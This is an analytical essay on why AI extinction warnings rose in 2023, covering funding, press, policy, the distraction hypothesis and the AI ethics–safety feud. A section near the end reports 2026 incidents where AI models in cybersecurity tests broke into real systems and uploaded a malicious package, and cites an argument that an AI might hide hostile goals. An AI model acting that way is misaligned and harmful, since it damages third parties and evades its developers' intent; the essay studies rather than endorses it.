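Weiss-Blatt's account of what she calls the "AI panic" combines money, organisations and the press. By the end of 2023, she had counted half a billion dollars given by effective altruist donors since 2014 to groups working on existential risk. In her view, this money paid for a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" of institutes, forums and lobbyists, which was ready when ChatGPT appeared. Reporters then quoted its members as independent experts. Alarming claims spread from the press to politicians, who invited Max Tegmark to a Senate forum and Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, to the House of Lords.

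She has since raised her total to over $1 billion. In a post on X, reproduced in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she says that two earlier sums, of $500 million and $883 million, left out $665 million for the Future of Life Institute. In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, used the new total to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, said that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports both claims.

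A small number of donors did pay for most of the field, and news stories seldom mentioned it. But the billion dollars is a poor measure of spending on persuasion. It includes technical research that most people will never hear about, and it counts the cryptocurrency gift in full, although the institute also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology and may not have spent it all. Weiss-Blatt also wrote in 2023 that Musk supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds, which is hard to reconcile with her later figure for it.

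She acknowledges that many signatories of the pause letter didn't believe in existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. This is more consistent with a letter that appealed to people with different concerns than with a coordinated campaign promoting one message.

Sacks's comparison with China is weaker. The two countries differ in their media, politics and recent economic history, and a single poll can't show whether American opinion changed after the grants. The Monmouth polls are a better test. By April 2015, before Open Philanthropy's AI programme existed, 44% of Americans were worried about extinction. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about.

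Adelstein also replied that wealthy people agreeing with a warning "isn't an argument against it". Moskovitz's money no more disproves the argument about loss of control than Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League disproves Buolamwini's error rates. For a legislator deciding whether to regulate AI, the validity of the doomsday claims matters more than anything else. Weiss-Blatt disagrees in Freethink, where she calls the scenarios "riddled with holes" and says "the validity of the claims hardly matters" at this point.

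Funding still matters, because agreement among ten researchers is less convincing if one foundation chose and paid them all. Weiss-Blatt therefore wants reporters to ask who is issuing a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. This is good advice for covering both communities. Timnit Gebru's institute started with $3.7 million from donors including Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller, and Gebru worried about depending on them. If she antagonised a potential funder, she wrote in a passage quoted by Tech Brew (2021), "it is not only my job on the line", but her colleagues' jobs too.

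### Did the companies benefit?

After the one-sentence statement, the Columbia Journalism Review reported a common complaint that industry leaders exaggerated the threat to seem all-powerful and responsible while selling products that already did harm. The linguist Emily Bender compared them to the villains in the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, who dress up as monsters to scare people away from their crimes, and wrote that the public should "remove their mask".

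The complaint is that talk of extinction is advertising, because a product that could end the world must be powerful, and that it invites favourable regulation, because a licence for large models would be a small expense for OpenAI but a serious obstacle for a new rival. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, which fits the regulatory claim better. Meta was competing for the same customers, so it would have had the same reason to advertise, but it was giving its models away, and licensing would have made that harder.

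A common reply to the claim that AI executives invented the risk of extinction to sell chatbots is that the warnings are older than their companies. Yudkowsky and his colleagues founded what became MIRI in 2000, ten years before DeepMind and 15 before OpenAI. The companies also partly grew out of the warnings. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claimed in a 2024 post quoted in Freethink that the site's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Executives who talked about extinction in 2023 had therefore probably believed in the risk for years. This counts against the claim that they invented it, though a sincere belief can also help a company commercially.

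Another answer is that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill intended to address such warnings. Their opposition shows that they wouldn't accept just any regulation, but it doesn't disprove the charge, since a company seeking favourable rules would also oppose unfavourable ones.

John Mecklin, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was less interested in motives. The *Columbia Journalism Review* asked him whether AI developers were so different from the Manhattan Project veterans who founded his magazine in 1945 to warn about the bomb. He replied that the *Bulletin*'s contributors had varied views, and that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's dangers seriously. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, also makes its argument without alleging a hidden motive. Its position paper objects to portrayals of AI as either saviour or existential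 threat because both leave out who is responsible.

AI companies' interests do not explain when the shift happened. Yudkowsky's podcast interview, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation all came before the company heads signed a statement on AI risk, and the pause letter asked those companies to pause training more powerful systems. Their interests do help explain what came next. The statement demanded nothing specific, and governments settled for voluntary cooperation on testing.

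### What readers clicked on

Weiss-Blatt also blames ordinary news judgement, and gives several examples. Microsoft's chief technology officer called Roose's conversation with the Bing chatbot "one of the most-read stories in *New York Times* history". A *Guardian* writer said the paper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its article on the best case. A *Financial Times* essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's website the day it appeared. These are anecdotes, and the *Guardian* figure compares only two articles, but an editor who saw such numbers would have wanted more such stories. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, described a contest of one-upmanship in which "the more outlandish the claims, the better". By June 2023 *Time* had "The End of Humanity" on its cover.

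The journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed for Freethink gave several reasons. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said one of the main purposes of news is to hold people accountable, and congratulating a company on good AI doesn't do that. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica thought decades of films had prepared everyone for an AI takeover. Karen Hao, then at the *Wall Street Journal*, said people could see what AI was already doing wrong and so feared what later misuse would bring.

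Editors' preference for conflict, famous names and bad news can explain why a good alarming story about AI spread so far, but not why the subject of these stories changed. Editors liked the same things just as much in 2018, when they found them in Amazon's software matching members of Congress to mugshots, and later in the arrest of Robert Williams on his front lawn.

Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, doubts that most coverage was alarming. Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute at Oxford, cites the institute's 2018 study of British news. Nearly 60% of the articles about AI in that study followed a company's product, initiative or announcement, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. A later review of 30 studies found mostly positive coverage that treated AI as an economic subject. Nielsen accepts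 that some outlets favored stories about killer robots, but thinks the more common fault is repeating companies' claims.

These findings suggest why the May statement got more respectful coverage than Yudkowsky's essay. Reporters were used to getting their AI stories from companies, and companies were now the source of a story about extinction.

News judgement also helps explain why the excitement faded, because predictions that everyone will die stop being news when they are repeated. Weiss-Blatt noticed that the mood was turning from threat to opportunity, and that campaigners were replacing "extinction" with phrases such as "national security".

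### Experts and the thing to be governed

The political scientist Hendrik Schopmans looks at an earlier stage, before a government chooses a policy. To govern something, officials need a description of what it is and what is wrong with it, which they get from experts. In *The global governance of … what exactly?*, Schopmans (2026) argues that rival groups of experts have competed to describe AI for officials, and that their struggle shaped both how AI reached the international agenda and the institutions that followed. The description that officials accept then favours some remedies over others, as in the hiring example.

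In *The Limits of Authoritative Knowledge*, Schopmans calls AI a "future object" because much of what people want to govern doesn't exist yet. Experts compete over other subjects too, but Schopmans thinks AI is a special case. Scientists can settle disagreements about the climate by measuring it. As a future object becomes more politically important, experts disagree more about what it is, and they have no common language for resolving the disagreement.

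*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) identifies three competing groups, a division that describes 2023 well. One group warns of an apocalypse caused by artificial general intelligence, another wants to accelerate AI, and the third, scholars critical of AI, emphasises surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. Each group has its own manifestos and its own experts. When the documentary *The AI Doc* put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) called it false balance and described Yudkowsky as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic".

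Governments had favored AI ethics over AI safety. Campos and Schiff note that the field of AI ethics was unusually successful for its age, and that government documents on AI strategy routinely included long sections on ethics. At Bletchley, the host government chose "frontier AI" as the subject, which suited AI safety. On the same day, Vice President Harris and the ten foundations promoted a wider set of concerns that included workers, democracy and civil rights. People were now arguing about what AI was in official meetings, and the answer affected who was invited and what the new institutes tested.

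Schopmans also expected international bodies to act less decisively while experts disagreed. The evidence is mixed. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, but the European Union, his main example, adopted its AI Act in 2024 even though the experts had not reached agreement. The contest between experts had already lasted a decade, so it can't explain why public discussion changed in one particular spring. It better explains why the disagreement grew once governments became interested, and why the winners' vocabulary stayed in use after the news coverage faded.

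### The date, the size and what lasted

The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 best explain when the shift happened, because none of the other possible causes changed enough that winter. Editors wanted the same kinds of story as before, the experts were continuing an old argument, and most of the grants for mass outreach had not yet been made. Public warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the company heads then explain how a startling idea on a podcast became something a press secretary had to take seriously. After that, news values increased the coverage.

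A chatbot that anyone could try might alone have led mainly to arguments about plagiarism, jobs and bias. But donors had spent years supporting a movement with a detailed theory of how AI could end in catastrophe, and its members could explain that theory as soon as reporters asked. Without them, Hinton would probably still have spoken out, but there might have been no pause letter and no statement for him to sign. From 2015 to 2022, the movement had money and famous supporters but no product that the public could try, and its audience stayed small.

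The warnings have lasted because governments set up institutes to study catastrophic risk, foundations now pay for videos and journalism fellowships, and the companies can tolerate a concern that has so far produced mostly voluntary commitments. No one can say exactly how much each cause contributed to the shift, since it happened only once and several of the causes occurred within weeks of one another.

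## Whether warnings of extinction drew attention from present harms

Within a month of the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It is the best-known version of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Scholars had made the same complaint in 2020 about *The Terminator* and Bostrom's book. By June 2023 it mattered more whether they were right, because governments were deciding what to regulate and foundations what to fund.

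### The argument and its premises

In its simplest form, the hypothesis rests on three premises:

1. The public, the press and governments can attend to only so much at once.
2. Existential risk and present harms compete for the same attention.
3. Existential risk usually wins, because extinction is more dramatic than a biased shortlist and more famous people warn about it.

If all three are true, every warning of extinction leaves a little less attention for people like Robert Williams.

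Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on runaway AI can't spend the same morning on face recognition. It is much less certain that warnings of extinction take attention from present harms in particular. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that the public broadly favours strong rules for AI but ranks the issue low beside other public concerns, so stories about extinction could instead displace stories about housing or football. They could also lead readers who had never thought about AI to learn about bias. Some work serves both causes. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued in August 2023 that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

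The *Nature* editorial's argument rested more on who gained from talk of extinction than on attention being limited. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two complaints. One is that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The other is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

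For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Their response to the claim about executives is weaker. They point out that academics and campaigners also signed the statement on extinction, but signing a statement is different from getting a meeting with the president. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about an AI takeover may see little point in paying to remove bias from training data. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

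The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected to the editorial on other grounds, first in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and then in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The second title sums up a rule of risk management, that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000, while its engineers put it nearer one in 100.

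Price suggests the safety record of airlines, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. *Nature* would have needed to be nearly certain that the risk was below this limit to dismiss the danger responsibly. Price says the journal can't have had the expertise to be so sure when scientists as eminent as Stuart Russell disagreed.

This is a good reply to the editorial's word "fearmongering", but it doesn't address the second premise. A danger can deserve attention and still take it from something else, and Price accepts that time and money are finite. Calling the warnings a "distraction" makes a factual claim, that attention moved, and a judgement that it should not have. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could agree that attention moved and think the change was sensible. Evidence can't settle the judgement without settling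 how large the risk is, but it can test the factual claim.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best test so far was done on individual readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice. The first experiment, in February 2024, recruited 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom. The third, in June, recruited 4,800 Americans.

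Three groups of participants each read five news headlines, with a few lines of introduction to each. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers took the headlines from real articles and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. The later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be if they happened.

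Change in ratings after reading headlines about existential risk, compared with the control group (in points; a dash means the experiment did not use that scale):

| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
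| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*\* Not statistically significant at the usual 5% level once the researchers had allowed for the number of tests they ran.*

The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment they made people think it was more capable of doing so. In the June experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

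One result does suggest distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect disappeared in the June experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category. The May difference was probably due to chance, but the June participants were all American, so their results don't rule out an effect specific to British readers.

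The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe more carefully as showing no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Participants also rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of immediate ones. Taken literally, those ratings would make human extinction roughly as significant as biased software, so many participants may not have been picturing extinction when they answered.

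A more basic limitation is that people can raise their rating of one risk without lowering their rating of another. Someone might rate bias at 8 and extinction at 3, then raise extinction to 5 after reading the headlines. Their concern about bias hasn't fallen, but if they divide a $100 donation in proportion to their concern, the share for bias drops from about $73 to about $62. The hypothesis is about this kind of choice. The first two experiments also asked for rankings, but the paper's test of distraction uses the ratings.

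Reading five headlines once is also very different from reading the news for two years. By February 2024 the control group had already lived through the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the Bletchley summit, so the experiment measured only the effect of a few more headlines. Any effect that builds up slowly would have reached both groups before the experiment began. A survey of readers also can't show which stories an editor turned down or which team lost its budget.

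Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, in a University of Zurich announcement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether warnings diverted funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The distraction hypothesis has failed a large and well-designed test of how a warning of extinction affects people who have just read it. Whether years of such warnings slowly changed people's priorities is still unknown.

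### Searches, followers and news space

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the safety community than to AI ethics, but was annoyed that people on both sides had made confident claims without checking them.

Grunewald first compared Google searches before and after the wave of extinction stories in spring 2023. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and most of the field's researchers and organisations were more common after the wave than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the wave. This could simply have reflected growing interest in AI as a whole, so Grunewald built a statistical model to separate that from the effect of interest in existential risk. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation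 (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

The model assumes that nothing else drove interest in both subjects, which Grunewald admits is false. It also implies that interest in existential risk reduced searches for Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on the subject. The simple before-and-after comparison is easier to trust, but it shows only that interest in AI ethics did not collapse.

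On Twitter, people who campaign about present harms gained followers faster that spring than before. Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who criticises exaggerated claims about AI, each had a sudden jump in followers. Reporters who had just quoted Hinton probably wanted someone to disagree with him, and if so, the warnings gave their critics a larger audience. But critics can gain followers without drawing attention to present harms. If Bender spent an interview explaining why AI would not kill everyone, some listeners might have followed her without learning anything about wrongful arrests.

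In counts of news coverage, discrimination came up more often than existential risk, which is some evidence against the hypothesis that warnings of extinction drew attention from present harms. But the counts don't measure what editors would have published if there had been fewer such warnings, so the hypothesis remains untested for news coverage.

### What governments did

In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini argued more specifically that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and "legislative attention". Her claim can be tested against US policy that year. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued within weeks of her claim and five months after the statement on extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights.

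California was another case in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risks. He argued that a law about the largest models could overlook smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. In these two places, at least, Buolamwini's prediction about legislators was wrong.

Britain fits the hypothesis better. Its earlier policy was to regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that after the new chatbots set off widespread talk of "existential threats", the government changed its approach in response to what it perceived as a crisis threatening humanity. In Cheung's account, deciding what officials treat as an AI problem is becoming a distinct kind of power. An earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons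 in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024), describes concerns that a focus on threats to humanity can miss, which Cheung calls "messier and more mundane" than human extinction. They include chatbots that replace journalists and a public sphere in which people increasingly talk to machines instead of one another.

The programme for the Bletchley summit supports Cheung's account. Grunewald counted three of its four roundtables on risks as related to existential risk, while the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they didn't mean to play down bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international and national bodies could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. That defence is reasonable for a two-day meeting but weaker for the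 permanent institute that Britain set up at the same time, because staff and money used to test frontier models for dangerous abilities aren't available for checking welfare software.

The British case supports part of the hypothesis, since warnings of extinction did change what a government chose to work on. It is harder to show that work on present harms shrank as a result, because Cheung's study explains why policy changed but doesn't measure what would have happened without the warnings.

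The UK Government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes the announcement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, although its remit had until then included some risks to society. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports experts' fears that the government was turning from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute also saw a turn towards defence, citing the AI Security Institute's partnership with the research arm of the Ministry of Defence.

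A body that owed its existence partly to warnings of extinction had dropped bias, as the distraction hypothesis would predict, but extinction was losing attention too. Brookings describes how policymakers at the AI summit in Paris that same month moved away from existential risk. Brookings approved, arguing that resources were limited and more urgent risks needed them. That argument used the first premise of the distraction hypothesis against AI safety. Economic growth and national security gained attention from both changes.

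The same thing happened at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. According to Computer Weekly, the institute closed, completed or spun out 78 research projects because of a change of strategy. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) says the projects at risk included work on online safety and health inequality. It attributes the cuts to money troubles and to a government that wanted the institute to work on defence. Researchers on present harms did lose support in Britain, but the government's interest in defence research explains this better than fear of superintelligence does.

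### Grants and company ethics teams

Grunewald found no sign that AI ethics organisations struggled to raise money after the spring of 2023, as they should have if warnings of extinction had drawn donors away. Timnit Gebru's institute received $1 million over three years from the Ford Foundation in 2021, and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. The MacArthur Foundation increased its support for AI for the People, a nonprofit concerned with racial justice, from $200,000 to $350,000, each over two years. Donors can take many months to agree a grant, so some of these decisions may date from before the pause letter. But the foundations behind AI ethics have since promised far larger sums, most recently through Humanity AI, so the prediction that philanthropy for present harms would fall was wrong. Such giving might have grown faster without the competition, but nobody has tested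 that or checked whether public research funders changed what they paid for.

Inside companies, work on present harms did suffer visible losses.

| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta | Disbands its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers |
| October 2022 | Microsoft | Cuts its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, to about seven |
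| Autumn 2022 | Twitter | Cuts its ethical AI team within days of Elon Musk's takeover |
| 6 March 2023 | Microsoft | Eliminates what is left of the ethics and society team |
| March 2023 | Amazon | Lays off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service |
| November 2023 | Meta | Breaks up its Responsible AI team |

Most of these cuts are reported in Bove (2023), *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, which *Fortune* published on the day the pause letter came out. All but the last happened before the letter, and the first three happened before ChatGPT was released, so the cuts are hard to blame on warnings of extinction.

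Cost-cutting explains some of the layoffs of AI ethics staff. Technology companies had laid off more than 300,000 people since the start of 2022. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* puts the number of ethics staff among them in the dozens, a small fraction of the total. The losses still mattered because the teams were tiny, but a company laying off 10,000 people could include seven ethics workers to save money, whatever it believed about superintelligence.

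Microsoft was also rushing to release products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording of a meeting after the October cut. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. The team had been studying the risks of putting those models into Microsoft's products. It had warned, for example, that the company's image generator could copy living artists' styles, and suggested blocking their names as prompts. Employees say Microsoft didn't adopt the suggestion, though the company says it modified the tool before launch.

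The companies dispute the broader account. Microsoft told *Fortune* that it still had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics, many of them now inside product teams. Meta said it had reassigned most of the Responsible Innovation team, and Google denied reports that it had cut responsible AI jobs. The companies may be right about the numbers, but a headcount wouldn't show whether anyone still did the work of Microsoft's ethics and society team. A former Microsoft employee told Platformer that product staff often couldn't see how the company's principles applied to their work, and that the team's job had been to show them.

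Only the last cut in the table, Meta's, came late enough for warnings of extinction to have played a part, and they are unlikely to have done so. Meta's leaders, including LeCun, had not signed the statement on extinction. Reuters, citing a report in The Information, said that most of the team would move to generative AI, where Meta was putting more of its resources. That same month Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, warned that speculation about the future must not draw attention away from the problems AI was already causing.

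## How the two communities argued with each other

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, he said that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less two names for the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has worked mostly on the safety side, begins *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) with this story, which he considers exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

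Piper (2022) introduced Vox readers to the quarrel in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, published in August 2022. Piper thought the two communities were often working on similar problems and had no need to fight. She pointed out that climate scientists who study the present effects of warming don't usually condemn colleagues who study the long-term effects.

The comparison with climate scientists is weaker than it looks, because both kinds of climate scientist agree that the planet is warming. In AI, many people concerned with bias and surveillance thought the danger of a future catastrophe was imaginary, so they saw work on it as a waste of money and talent.

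### The charge of speculation

The pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*. On 31 March 2023, two days after the letter came out, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who co-wrote the paper, published a reply. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

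In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they object to fantasies of an AI utopia as much as to fantasies of an apocalypse. Both exaggerate what the software can do and encourage people to imagine a mind behind it. People then trust its output too readily and blame the machine for what a company did. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* gives their alternative, which is regulation focused on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. (DAIR is Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute.)

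Other critics accepted more of the letter's premise. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed that people should think about AI's long-term impact, but complained that "sci-fi worries" had taken over the discussion. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, argued that present-day AI could already affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. On that view, AI can add to existential risk without ever matching human intelligence, a position that fits poorly with both communities' usual accounts.

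In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said it was sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating. That is true, but without some reason to think such an event could happen, the same reasoning would justify precautions against almost anything.

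Häggström argues that evolution produced human intelligence through crude trial and error, so it would be strange if nothing better were possible. He adds that a more capable machine might not care about people, and if its goal conflicted with theirs, it would have reason to hide this until it was strong enough to win. He grants that this is not a proof. In 2023 the critics could fairly say that it was a chain of arguments supported by few observations.

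A common objection was that language models only produce text and robots were still clumsy. Häggström answered that a model could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. In 2026, models affected the outside world more directly than by persuading or deceiving people.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were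 real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

These incidents settle part of the argument by showing that a capable model may pursue a task in ways that its developer did not want and that harm strangers.

These cases are weaker evidence for loss of control. The tests required hacking, so the models had not invented a goal of their own, and they had been told the targets weren't real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, although that finding doesn't cover a separate incident reported by British government testers. The models ignored signs that they were doing damage, but this doesn't show that they would resist being switched off. The case for expecting such resistance still depends largely on arguments like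 Häggström's.

The incidents also support what *Stochastic Parrots* said about responsibility. People at an AI company set up a dangerous test, somebody got the configuration wrong, and outsiders bore the consequences. Anyone who says only that "the AI escaped" leaves those people out. But the configuration error isn't the whole explanation, since the models had evidence that the systems were real and carried on. A regulator would need to ask about both the people and the models, and neither community's usual questions cover both.

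### Hinton, Gebru and the people already harmed

A second argument was about whom the warnings overlooked. Korn reported that on 2 May 2023, the day after his resignation from Google became public, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN he wanted to "blow the whistle" on machines that were getting smarter than people. He also said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Gebru had left Google in a bitter dispute over her research while Hinton worked there.

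*Fast Company* put this remark to Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of AI Now and by then president of the Signal Foundation. *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* (Hasnain) quotes her as finding it "stunning" that anyone would say this about harms that were already happening and that Black people, women and disabled people felt most acutely. In the same interview, she called Hinton's media appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who hadn't shown up when Gebru and Mitchell were taking risks much earlier in their careers. According to Fortune (2023), Mitchell was also upset that Hinton had not used his decade of influence at Google to speak out, particularly after Gebru's departure.

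Hinton compared the worst that each danger could lead to, while Whittaker asked who was already suffering. Extinction would be worse than biased software, so by his measure he was right, if extinction is a real possibility. But that doesn't answer the complaint about his conduct. A famous scientist could have defended Gebru in 2020 at less risk to himself than she had taken. Whether he should have done so has no bearing on whether machines will escape control, but the complaint helps explain why some of her colleagues weren't inclined to listen to him.

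Hinton later gave *Rolling Stone* a more careful version, which Häggström quotes. He called replacement by digital intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres of maliciously cutting the second part when they quoted him in a 2024 paper. Such a cut would matter because it could make Hinton seem to dismiss bias and discrimination, when he was only ranking them as the less serious threat.

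The complaint about who gets overlooked is also about who does the research. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the two communities' accusations against each other. AI ethics researchers describe AI safety as a field of highly educated white men from a few elite universities who claim to speak for humanity. Gebru described a similar problem in AI research as a whole, telling Rolling Stone India (*These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI*, 2023) that she would see four or five Black people at an entire academic conference. Researchers in such a field can easily miss problems they never encounter. The problems they do notice may still be real, though, and an extinction would also kill the people Whittaker listed.

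Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had started his essay expecting to find them on both sides. Safety researchers he talked to almost never complained about what ethicists worked on, only about being told that their own warnings were harmful and should stop. This is one participant's impression, and it may partly reflect the safety researchers' stronger position. Their concerns had just become the subject of an international summit, so they had little reason to ask anyone else to step aside. Safety advocates could also neglect ethics researchers' concerns without calling for silence, and Bristow and colleagues record complaints that they had dismissed those concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status.

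### The TESCREAL critique

In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors had also called longtermism a "dangerous ideology", as TechCrunch reported in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru and Torres extended this criticism to six other movements in "The TESCREAL Bundle", which *First Monday* published in April 2024.

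TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The rationalists are the community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing.

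Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies treat artificial general intelligence as an obvious thing to build. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the ideals behind it to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, divides this history into two waves. The first tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, and the second looked to new technology to improve people. Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices about race, class and disability survive in the movement to build general AI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability.

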